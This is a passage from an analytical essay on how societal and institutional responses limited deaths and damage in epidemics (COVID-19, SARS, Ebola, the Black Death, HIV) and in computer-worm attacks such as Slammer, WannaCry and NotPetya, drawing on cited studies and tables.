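Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimate how much the American response reduced deaths. They find that R fell to about 1 early in all fifty states and stayed near 1 throughout 2020. Total deaths then grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially, as the plateau model predicts. The table gives their model's results for February 2020 to February 2024.

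| Scenario | US deaths |
|---|---|
| Actual behaviour, with vaccines | 1.18 million |
| Actual behaviour, without vaccines | 1.98 million |
| No change in behaviour, vaccines from the end of 2020 | 3.35 million |

Their main estimate, about 800,000 lives saved, is the difference between the first two rows. Fewer than 20 percent of Americans had caught the virus by January 2021, when vaccination was beginning, and about 68 percent were vaccinated before their first infection. Nearly all of that 68 percent would eventually have caught the virus with no protection if there had been no vaccines. Caution was also necessary to save those lives, because without it most people would have been infected by late summer 2020, months before a vaccine was available.

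Delaying infections had some value in itself, because COVID-19 became less deadly over time. The model uses an assumed fatality rate of 1 percent for infections in 2020, 0.5 percent for those in 2021 and 0.15 percent for previously uninfected people who caught the later Omicron variant. This decline is the main reason the second row is so much lower than the third. But Atkeson and Kissler warn against claiming that the response saved more than 2 million lives, because in the third scenario nobody changes their behaviour even when 60,000 Americans are dying each day at the peak.

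The benefit of vaccines is itself uncertain. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates that they saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. The US estimate is almost a third of that total, even though the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population, so at least one of the two estimates is probably well off.

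Even so, vaccine development was an impressive emergency mobilisation. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines in Britain and the United States that December. The US government paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown that they worked. Before the pandemic, planners had doubted that vaccines delivered on such a schedule would help. Atkeson and Kissler cite a 2006 study of pandemic influenza that concluded vaccines would have "almost no effect" if they came more than 120 days after the first case, because the epidemic would already be over.

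When daily deaths plateau, total deaths are roughly the daily toll that people tolerate multiplied by the time until a vaccine arrives. Mobilisation shortens that time and, unlike private caution, can continue when deaths fall. But it limits the total only if people stay cautious until the vaccine arrives, and Atkeson and Kissler find that caution weakened in late 2020. Their model fits the later waves only if people's response to a given number of deaths dropped to 35 percent of its earlier strength.

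### Manaus and the limits of immunity

Without a vaccine, an epidemic may end only when too few people are left to infect. Manaus, a city of about two million in the Brazilian Amazon, came close to being a test of this. Atkeson and Kissler cite antibody surveys indicating that 75 percent of its people caught COVID-19 in the first wave. With an R0 of 3, herd immunity requires 67 percent, so the epidemic should have been over.

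Manaus, Brazil, had a devastating second wave in January 2021, and hospitals ran out of oxygen, even though surveys had indicated that many residents had already been infected. *Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence* (Sabino et al., 2021) suggests several possible reasons. The surveys may have overestimated how many people had been infected, immunity may have faded, and new variants may have evaded immunity or spread more easily. If the surveys were wrong, Manaus never reached herd immunity and provides little evidence about whether it works. If the variants were responsible, the number of susceptible people can rise again within a year.

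American data support the second possibility for later variants. Atkeson and Kissler conclude that fading immunity and new variants made herd immunity irrelevant in the end, and they cite an estimate that 94 percent of Americans had been infected by late 2022. Past infection still protected people well against death. Immunity to COVID-19 therefore limited deaths much more reliably than infections, but only for people who had survived a first infection or been vaccinated.

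### Typical outcomes and the worst ones

The measured effects range from modest to total. Early action in American cities in 1918 was associated with about 20 percent fewer deaths. In Atkeson and Kissler's model, caution and vaccines together reduced deaths by 65 percent compared with no change in behaviour, but this figure overstates the effect of policy. The largest effects come from responses that keep a disease out or hold R below 1. Atkeson and Kissler cite an estimate that changes in sexual behaviour and targeted vaccination limited Britain's 2022 mpox outbreak to 3,250 recorded cases, compared with about 169,000 in an uncontrolled epidemic.

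Reducing every death toll by the same proportion does much less to make catastrophes rarer when the tail is heavy. With a tail exponent of 0.5, even the tenfold reduction that Lim and colleagues consider possible would make events above any given size only 68 percent rarer. To make catastrophes rarer than that, societal response has to reduce the largest death tolls by a larger proportion than typical ones.

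The 1918 cities show no sign of this. The table compares the 21 cities that acted in under a week with the 22 that took longer, using figures from Markel and colleagues.

| Total excess deaths per 100,000 | Faster cities | Slower cities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly hit (25th percentile) | 359 | 530 | 32% lower |
| Median | 451 | 580 | 22% lower |
| Heavily hit (75th percentile) | 505 | 655 | 23% lower |
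| Worst hit | 610 (Nashville) | 807 (Pittsburgh) | 24% lower |

The median and worst death rates were both lower among cities that acted fast, by similar proportions, as would be expected if fast action reduced damage uniformly. But with only 43 cities and a fourfold range of death rates, a moderate difference between the two reductions could easily go undetected.

During COVID-19, response seems to have helped typical places more than the worst-hit ones. A British forecast from March 2020 predicted that 75 percent of people would be infected by late summer if nobody tried to slow the virus. In the United States, fewer than 20 percent of people had been infected before 2021, while Manaus had about as many infections as forecast for no response. New York City's first wave, the worst in the country, came before people there had reacted to clear warnings from Italy. Slow or weak responses leave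 some places almost as badly off as no response would, so differences in response can widen the gap between typical and worst outcomes.

That is a pattern across places, but the largest catastrophes depend on what most of the world does. The optimistic argument is that a deadlier disease would provoke a stronger response everywhere. Comparisons within one epidemic can't test this, because they hold the disease constant. The obvious alternative is to compare the 1918 influenza with COVID-19, and that comparison is evidence against the argument. Influenza killed 500 of every 100,000 people in the American cities in 24 weeks, while COVID-19 killed about 355 of every 100,000 Americans in four years. Yet by the estimates Atkeson and Kissler cite, measures in 1918 cut transmission by less than half and lasted less than fifteen weeks, whereas Americans held COVID-19 back for well over a year.

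Atkeson and Kissler regard this as an unsolved puzzle. Americans in 2020 were richer, many could work from home, and they had reason to hope for a vaccine, so the comparison doesn't refute the idea that people respond more strongly to deadlier diseases. It suggests, though, that what people have the means to do and whether they expect help may matter as much as how many are dying.

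## Case histories of outbreaks that were stopped and outbreaks that were not

To see which diseases a society can stop, it helps to follow individual outbreaks from their first cases and ask what ended them or why the response failed.

### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed about one in ten patients, probably emerged in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Four months later, on 12 March 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert. By then a traveller had carried the disease from Hong Kong to Singapore, and Beijing's outbreak, which became the world's largest, had begun. In late April, Beijing's hospitals admitted more than 100 SARS patients a day for several days. On 5 July, WHO announced that the last known chain of transmission had ended. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005)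 gives the final toll as more than 8,000 probable cases and 774 deaths.

Health workers stopped SARS without a vaccine or an effective drug by isolating patients, quarantining their contacts and controlling infection in hospitals. This was possible because of when patients became infectious. *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans* reports that the amount of virus in a patient peaked about ten days after symptoms began, and that people without symptoms apparently did not infect others. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* (Chowell et al., 2004) cites Hong Kong data in which patients entered hospital about five days after symptoms began. A typical patient was therefore in hospital about five days before becoming most infectious. Influenza is harder to control this way because people can infect others before they have recognisable symptoms (*Avian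 Influenza*).

Admission helped only if the hospital could contain the virus. In Singapore the first patient infected 20 other people, and the disease spread to three large hospitals in turn. Officials closed one entirely and moved everyone who might have been infected at another to a dedicated SARS hospital. By mid-June Singapore had 206 cases and 31 deaths (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2003, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*). Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues (2004, *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment*) consider the critical factor to be early detection and thorough tracing of contacts, including hospital visitors. In Beijing, health workers accounted for 16 percent of the 2,521 probable cases (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*).

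It is less clear why quarantining healthy contacts helped. Quarantine directly prevents infections mainly when people transmit a disease before they feel ill, which SARS patients apparently did not. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that quarantine in Taiwan worked indirectly, by helping officials find and isolate new patients sooner. Screening arriving travellers at borders had little documented effect, according to *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*.

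SARS ended while almost everyone in the world was still susceptible, which is strong evidence that a response can stop an epidemic that has already reached some 30 countries. The response was not especially fast, but responders had several days to find each patient. Similar measures failed in most countries against COVID-19, a related disease that people spread before symptoms appear.

### Ebola in West Africa and the projection of 1.4 million cases

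Ebola is easier to contain for much the same reason as SARS. People catch it from the body fluids of patients, who are most infectious late in the illness and after death. Outbreaks have usually been small. *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) reviewed all 17 known outbreaks of the main species of the virus and found a median of 60 cases.

The largest Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013. Doctors suspected cholera and Lassa fever, and 86 days passed between the first suspected case and the first diagnosis of Ebola. By then the virus had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after the diagnosis.

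In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. They thought the true number might be 2.5 times as high, or about 1.4 million. The epidemic ended in 2016 with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*.

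Comparing 1.4 million with 28,610 exaggerates the gap, because only the first figure includes unreported cases. Reported cases came to about a twentieth of the projection for reported cases. That gap is still large, and it could be due to changes in local behaviour, foreign aid or a projection that was too high.

The projection depended heavily on the assumed growth rate. Going from 8,000 cases at the end of September to 550,000 by 20 January takes about six doublings, or one every 18 days. If cases had doubled every 25 days, the total would have been about 180,000. Meltzer and colleagues cautioned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and that the highest figures would become very unlikely as aid arrived. But projections that allowed for a stronger response were also too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites one with a best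 case of 40,000 cases in a single Liberian county, more than occurred in the whole epidemic. The paper examines whether uneven exposure helped to end the epidemic. Ebola spreads mainly among relatives and carers, so it can run out of people to infect in one family or village while most of the country remains susceptible.

CDC's original model had projected 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014, but the country reported 6,525. In a later CDC study, *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) estimated that isolation and safer care prevented about 9,100 cases from 23 September onwards, or 55 percent of the gap. The rest must come from changes before 23 September or from a projection that was too high.

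Treatment units alone prevented about 2,200 of those cases, and community care with safer burials prevented about 4,500. Together they prevented more than the sum of the two because the effects of slower growth compound. These numbers are less precise than they look because Washington and Meltzer did not observe what percentage of patients were in each kind of care. They adjusted the percentages until the model matched the case counts, so the estimated effect of isolation may include a slowdown that had other causes.

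### Local behaviour and foreign aid

The best evidence for the effect of local behaviour comes from Lofa County in northern Liberia, which had 623 Ebola cases. Campaigners went door to door and spoke in churches and mosques. They met resistance and even violence at first, but people began to seek treatment sooner and stopped unsafe burials. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* (Fast, Mekaru and colleagues, 2015) simulated the outbreak with the treatment beds the county actually had but no change in behaviour. Half of the simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. There were too few beds to contain the outbreak, even though the simulations made them more effective by assuming that nobody in a treatment unit infected anyone else.

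Only a model that included changing behaviour fitted the data well, but it also had more parameters to adjust, so it should be expected to fit better. The outbreak ended by late November in 16 percent of the simulations without changes in behaviour, so luck could also have ended it, though it probably didn't.

Burials could spread Ebola because relatives often washed and touched the body. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* (Tiffany, Dalziel and colleagues, 2017) investigated 45 unsafe burials and estimated that Red Cross burial teams prevented between 1,411 and 10,452 infections, equivalent to 5 to 37 percent of the epidemic's recorded cases. The range is wide because almost half of the people who touched a body had also cared for the patient and may have caught Ebola then. The estimate counts only people infected at a burial or while caring for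 the patient, not the people they would have infected in turn.

The behavior of burial teams also affected whether families cooperated. *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* describes teams in Sierra Leone that loaded unmarked body bags onto trucks and kept relatives from watching the burial. This may have led families to hide deaths. Officials later adopted rules for safe and dignified burials.

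The effect of foreign aid is harder to assess. The United Nations set up its emergency mission on 18 September 2014, a month after weekly cases in Lofa had begun to fall, so it did not cause that decline. But foreign medical charities were already treating patients. In Sierra Leone, the main expansion of treatment centres coincided with efforts to improve community engagement and make funerals safer, as *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* points out, so the effects of these measures are difficult to separate.

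Changes in local behaviour probably did more than treatment beds supplied from abroad to turn the epidemic around in Liberia, though nobody can say reliably how much each contributed. The figure of 1.4 million cases was never a realistic forecast, because it assumed that people would go on as before while hundreds of thousands fell ill. Delay clearly made the epidemic worse. In CDC's model, each 30-day delay in expanding treatment roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases, as expected when cases double every 20 days.

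### What faster response achieved in 2025 and 2026

Two Ebola outbreaks in 2025 followed the older pattern, and each ended within a few months. One infected 14 people in Uganda, and the other infected 64 in Kasai, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The next outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic in history.

Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic, caused the outbreak. *Outbreak of Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first known clusters were among health workers in the DRC and that no approved vaccine or drug existed. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, three days after the outbreak was detected, which was far faster than in 2014.

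But the outbreak was detected late. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) estimate that the virus first infected a person around 19 February, 84 days before detection. The DRC already had 246 suspected cases when it declared the outbreak. In *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*, Rossow, McHale and colleagues (2026) count 5,458 confirmed cases in the first 100 days after detection, seven times as many as in the same period of the West African epidemic. The comparison may understate the difference, because the West African figure includes suspected cases.

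The table combines figures from Zomahoun and colleagues, allAfrica's *Ebola in DR Congo* (2026) and three editions of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The last column is calculated from the totals.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Average new cases per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 363 | – |
| 20 June | about 780 | 160 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 520 |
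| 6 October | 8,728 | 500 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 470 |

Since late August, new cases have stayed near 500 a week, so R has been close to 1. This resembles the plateau in models where people grow cautious as deaths rise, but surveillance could also be missing further growth. WHO reported in October that the epidemic was slowing in some areas and growing in others, so the national average hides local differences. Either way, a disease that kills about half of its confirmed patients has not led to a response strong enough to hold R clearly below 1.

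The scenarios CDC published in June again projected too many cases for the response that followed. Mooring and colleagues gave a 65 percent chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August if health workers isolated only 20 percent of patients, and a 94 percent chance of fewer than 10,000 if they isolated 70 percent. The official count was about 5,500, even though isolation was evidently poor. A WHO official in June rated the response at three or four out of ten, and in early autumn 264 of 372 newly reported deaths occurred outside treatment centres. Part of the difference arises because the simulations count every infection, while the official figures include only confirmed ones. Like the 2014 projection, the model also left out voluntary caution.

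Uganda faced the same virus and stopped it. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reports 20 confirmed cases, 15 imported from the DRC and five transmitted locally. Each case led to an average of 0.25 new ones, so even many more infected travellers would have caused only short chains of transmission. It helped that Uganda knew what to look for from the start. *The geography of waiting* reports that in 2022, Uganda took about six weeks to detect an outbreak of another Ebola species and had 164 confirmed and probable cases.

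### Why the response in the DRC fell short

The response had money and the pathogen was known, but responders lacked reliable access to the people at risk. Within about a month of the declaration, the response had 400 beds and two laboratories that could together test nearly 1,000 samples a day.

*Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an attack by armed rebels on the town of Cantine-Aloya in early November. The attackers killed 66 people, including three health workers, and burned down three health facilities. Three Ebola patients and 1,000 contacts fled. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with teams in the area, complained that much of the money never reached front-line workers and that surveillance kept failing. WHO reported in December that health workers were following up 79 to 84 percent of known contacts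 each week, against a target of 95 percent. These figures exclude unidentified contacts. The International Organization for Migration found 71 people with Ebola on travel routes that the authorities did not monitor.

These problems are common where outbreaks often start. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* found a median of 29 days from the start of an outbreak to its detection. In the three outbreaks with enough data, about 80 days passed before control measures such as vaccination began. Matson and colleagues find that the time taken to detect Ebola has hardly changed in more than 40 years, despite great progress in vaccines and treatment. Longer delays were associated with larger outbreaks, but places that detect Ebola slowly are often hard to work in for other reasons too.

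### The Black Death

In the cases described so far, responders knew how the disease spread or worked it out within months. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, nobody knew how it spread, and nobody worked it out during the epidemic. Cirillo and Taleb list its death toll as 75 to 200 million. Estimates of the share of Europe's population that died range from the traditional one third to the 60 percent proposed by the historian Ole Benedictow.

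People responded to the Black Death without knowing its cause. The medical faculty of Paris blamed a conjunction of planets for corrupting the air. Some towns banned travellers and cloth from stricken places, many people fled, and mobs murdered Jews whom they accused of poisoning wells. The disease is caused by a bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, which Alexandre Yersin identified only in 1894. It lives in rodents and spreads largely through fleas, although some patients also pass it on by coughing. Isolating the sick does little to stop fleas from moving from dead rats to people, and those who fled could carry infected fleas with them.

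A society can limit a disease without fully understanding it. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began keeping travellers from plague areas outside the city for a month, and later quarantines probably helped to drive plague out of western Europe. But cities developed these measures over generations of repeated epidemics, so they came too late to help the victims of the first one.

### Sixteenth-century Mexico

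Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, during the Spanish war against the Aztec Empire. Almost nobody there had immunity, so adults fell ill at the same time as children. Nahua witnesses later described people who starved because everyone who could have fed them was sick too. The emperor Cuitláhuac died of the disease within months of taking power, and the capital fell to a siege the following year. Cirillo and Taleb list 5 to 8 million deaths from the epidemic.

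Two later epidemics, known by the Nahuatl word *cocoliztli*, or pestilence, may have been as deadly. The same list gives 5 to 15 million deaths for 1545–1548 and 2 to 2.5 million for 1576–1580. Researchers still dispute the cause. Geneticists have found *Salmonella enterica*, which causes a typhoid-like fever, in the teeth of people buried during the first of the two, while other researchers suspect a haemorrhagic fever that drought made worse. By then the colonial authorities were also demanding labour and tribute and resettling whole communities. All of these tolls depend on estimates of Mexico's population before the conquest, and the highest estimates are several times the lowest.

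Models usually treat the infection fatality ratio as a fixed property of the disease, but the breakdown of care in Mexico suggests that it can rise with the number of people who are ill at once. If patients die because nobody brings them water, an epidemic that infects twice as many people kills more than twice as many. This effect would make the tail heavier instead of tempering it, which fits Hanson's suspicion that social collapse makes the largest disasters disproportionately deadly. War and forced labour make it impossible to say how much of the toll in Mexico came from this effect.

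### HIV

HIV passed from chimpanzees to people in central Africa early in the twentieth century, but doctors first described AIDS in June 1981. Untreated HIV typically takes about ten years to cause AIDS, and for most of that time infected people can pass on the virus without knowing they have it. The epidemiologist Jonathan Mann later estimated that 100,000 to 300,000 people already had the virus by 1980, when no government could have responded because nobody had noticed the disease.

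Cirillo and Taleb list 25 to 35 million deaths from HIV/AIDS. UNAIDS, the UN programme on the disease, estimates about 38 to 53 million up to the end of 2024.

The hidden phase explains only part of this. HIV spreads more slowly than influenza or Ebola, so societies had time to act after 1981, but they often wasted it. Scientists identified the virus within about two years and had a blood test by 1985, yet the great majority of infections came later. Stigma discouraged testing, some governments denied the problem, and effective treatment, available from 1996, was too expensive for most patients for years. People in some places changed their behaviour, but millions who felt well had no reason to think they were infectious.

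### How far the older failures apply to modern states

Smallpox is the best evidence that modern states can control epidemics better than premodern ones could. It killed millions in Mexico, but WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. The virus was still dangerous, but health workers could recognise patients by their rash, usually before they had infected many others, and vaccinate the people around each patient.

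But society's capacity to respond to an outbreak consists of people, who can fall ill. If a tenth of a population is sick at once, there are nine healthy people for each patient, but if half is sick there is only one, and some of the healthy will stay at home out of fear. Health workers are more exposed than most, as the SARS outbreak in Beijing and the first clusters in the DRC showed. Modern hospitals also depend on specialised systems, which Hanson sees as a weakness in a severe crisis.

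States can survive severe epidemics. European governments and churches mostly survived the Black Death, despite losing perhaps half of the people they served. Liberia and Sierra Leone, two of the poorest countries in the world and both recovering from civil war, ended their Ebola epidemics. However, Ebola infected only a small share of their populations, and they received help from countries with almost no cases. In a severe pandemic, every country might need its own nurses and supplies at the same time. No modern state has yet faced a disease that made half its workers ill at once and killed many of them, so recent successes are weak evidence of how well a response would work under those conditions.

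### What separates the successes from the failures

| Outbreak | Deaths | Could responders recognise most patients before they infected others? | Did they know how it spread? | Could they reach and care for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 774 | Yes | Within months | Yes |
| Ebola, Uganda, 2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014–2016 | 11,308 | Yes | Yes | Only after months |
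| Ebola, DRC, 2026 | 6,209 by 2 December | Yes | Yes | In some areas |
| Black Death | 75–200 million | No, because of fleas | No | Often not |
| Smallpox, Mexico, 1520 | 5–8 million | Yes, in principle | No | No |
| HIV | 25–53 million | No | Not before the 1980s | Often not before treatment was affordable |

The clearest successes meet all three conditions, and missing any one can be enough to let an epidemic grow. The trait that made SARS controllable was not enough in the DRC, where responders often couldn't reach patients. Early detection matters separately because it determines how many patients responders have to find. None of these conditions becomes easier to meet just because an epidemic is larger or deadlier. Fear and money can improve access, but they can't make an invisible infection visible, and a large enough epidemic reduces the number of people able to respond.

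Matson and colleagues list every known outbreak of Ebola's main species up to 2018, which gives a better idea of how often societies stop outbreaks than cases chosen for their fame or their lessons. Fifteen of the 17 outbreaks had no more than 318 cases, but the West African epidemic had more than 20 times as many cases as all the earlier outbreaks combined. Responders usually contain Ebola outbreaks while they are small, and the rare ones they fail to contain early cause nearly all the harm.

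## Case histories of computer worms and terrorist attacks

In most epidemics, cases take days or weeks to double. Infections by a computer worm can double in seconds, and a bomb or a hijacked plane does most of its damage at once. These attacks show what a society can do when it has very little time. Researchers also have good data on worms, because they can estimate how fast one is spreading from the probes it sends to unused internet addresses.

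### Slammer

Slammer began spreading at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 among computers running certain Microsoft database software. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection would grow to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes.

Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and didn't need a reply. Earlier worms had to wait for a target to answer before sending a copy of themselves. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that infected computers were sending more than 55 million probes a second after about three minutes. Growth then slowed because the probes had filled much of the available network capacity. Slammer still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and infected at least 75,000.

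Many network administrators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Blocking it was easy because few important programs used the same channel. But an hour was more than 400 doubling times, and by then almost every vulnerable computer was infected. The blocking freed up network capacity but did not prevent infections.

The Slammer worm stopped growing because of congestion and a shortage of new targets. It did limited harm because it carried no code to damage data, although its traffic alone disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency call centre. A version that erased disks could have done so before anyone responded. People reduced the damage only by acting in advance. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and everyone who installed it left fewer machines to infect.

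Slammer was also very noisy. *Slammer Worm Dissection* points out that if the worm had stopped sending probes after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. Many infected computers might never have been found, and the attacker could have used them later.

### WannaCry and the kill switch

The WannaCry worm encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread using EternalBlue, code that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit a software flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked EternalBlue in April 2017. WannaCry appeared at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May and soon hit hospitals across England.

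Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, was on holiday that day. He tells the story in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), on his blog, MalwareTech. When he came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm, he found many reports from hospitals. He obtained a copy of the worm, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address. He later told TechCentral that the number of systems contacting the address rose from about 5,000 to 200,000 within an hour.

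Hutchins wanted to track the infections and did not know that WannaCry would shut down if the address responded. More than three hours passed before he confirmed that he had stopped it. He believes that the worm's creators meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every web request, but implemented it badly.

Defenders were lucky that the worm had a flaw, but Hutchins found it partly because his job included registering suspicious addresses, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year. Keeping this address online also took work. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), attackers repeatedly tried to overwhelm the servers behind it, which would have let the worm resume.

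### How far WannaCry could have spread

Halstead and Righetti calculate what could have happened without WannaCry's kill switch. They start from about 230,000 infections in seven hours and assume that infections double every 1.2 hours until the worm has infected every vulnerable computer. About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could infect. They also assume that nobody had installed a patch, as if the worm had used a flaw unknown to Microsoft, and that every infection costs the same.

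| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

The last row slightly overshoots the number of vulnerable computers. On these assumptions, every four hours of delay multiplies the damage by ten, and the worm runs out of targets before dawn the next day in Britain. One attack can't establish an average, but if the average reaction time to such worms were seven hours and reaction times were exponentially distributed, as in the simple model of delay, the tail exponent would be only 0.25.

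The starting figures are uncertain. The worm would have doubled about six times in seven hours, so it would have reached 230,000 computers only if it began on about 4,000. Starting from a single computer, it would have had to double every 24 minutes, and at that rate it would have infected all 400 million about four hours later. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) finds that infected computers paused for varying periods between attempts to spread, which standard epidemic models leave out. The number of infections is also in dispute. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), the head of Kryptos Logic told the US Congress that the worm may have affected 1 to 2 million systems before the kill switch. A few weeks earlier, his company had estimated that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand.

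Halstead and Righetti regard the later rows of the table as much too high, for three reasons. Defenders would have had more time to disconnect computers and install patches. The spread would probably have slowed once the worm had infected a third to a half of its targets, because fewer remained. The cost per computer would also have fallen. A company that loses a tenth of its computers may have to close anyway, so losing the rest adds less to the cost, and technicians can use the same method to clean many machines.

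Saturation can't limit the damage much. If the worm had stopped at half of the 400 million computers, damage at the table's cost per computer would still have been about $1.7 trillion. A much lower figure depends on the cost per computer falling and on how fast defenders act, which nobody has measured at this scale. If the worm used an unknown flaw, defenders could disconnect computers at once but would have to wait for a patch. Attackers could also delay the damage until the worm had spread widely, although this would make the worm harder to write, as Halstead and Righetti note.

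Their rough upper bound for a worm today, $150 billion, comes from a different source, three scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. In these scenarios, a worm spreads by email and causes total losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. The scenarios imply that it infects between 30 and 73 million computers, at a cost of about $2,600 each. At that cost, a $150 billion loss would mean about 58 million infected computers, or about a seventh of the 400 million in the extrapolation.

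Lloyd's consulted experts who thought that a worm could infect only about 40 percent of a company's network. Yet WannaCry reportedly infected 90 percent of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Lloyd's also assumed that an employee had to open a file before the worm could enter a company, which was not true of WannaCry. But security software has improved since 2017 and might detect a computer that suddenly starts probing thousands of others. The bound of $150 billion is therefore an informed guess. Even if it is right, an attack could still cost 15 times as much as any so far.

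### Why many people still did not patch

After Hutchins registered the address, WannaCry kept copying itself to new computers but shut down on arrival. Kryptos Logic estimated that this kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in the first two weeks. The owners of those computers saw no locked files, and many probably assumed they were safe.

Modified versions of WannaCry appeared about a day after the original but hardly spread, partly because organisations had begun to lock down their networks and partly because researchers quickly registered the new kill-switch addresses. But four weeks later, the kill switch blocked about 275,000 infection attempts in two days from a single American health system. Neino thought the health system was probably still unaware of the problem.

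In the epidemic models, people become less cautious as visible harm falls. Something similar happened here even though infections had not fallen, because the kill switch prevented the harm that would have alerted people to the flaw. It did not fix the flaw, so the next attacker could still use it.

### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, more than six weeks after WannaCry, and used the same exploit. The US government attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. According to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), the attackers hid the worm in updates to M.E.Doc, tax software used by about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses. NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers, so it could move from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. It demanded a ransom, but victims could not recover their data.

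The Danish company Maersk, which managed nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. By then the worm had wiped tens of thousands of computers and paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports.

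Maersk then found it had lost its domain controllers, about 150 servers that determine who can use which systems. Each could restore the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. (Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* places this server in Lagos, Nigeria.) The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew with it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and full recovery took nearly two months.

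The infection was over before people could do much about it, but the costs kept rising for as long as Maersk couldn't work normally. Employees helped limit those costs by taking bookings on WhatsApp and personal email accounts and keeping records on paper. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said it lost only 20 percent of its shipping volume during the outage. Maersk put its total costs at $250 million to $300 million, although some of its staff reportedly thought this too low.

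Such delayed costs may be most of the damage from a large worm. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate by Crosignani and colleagues that NotPetya cost eight large companies $1.8 billion directly and reduced revenue at businesses that depended on them by $7.3 billion. Fast recovery can therefore limit the total damage even when nobody can stop the infection in time. But Maersk recovered as fast as it did because of a power cut. Maersk and the consultancy Deloitte also had up to 600 people working on the rebuild at once, and a worm that hit many more companies would leave fewer outside specialists to help each one.

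NotPetya could also have spread much further. It used EternalBlue only within networks, whereas WannaCry also used it to spread between them. About three quarters of infections were in Ukraine because the attackers aimed the worm there, not because defenders elsewhere had contained it.

### Learning between worms

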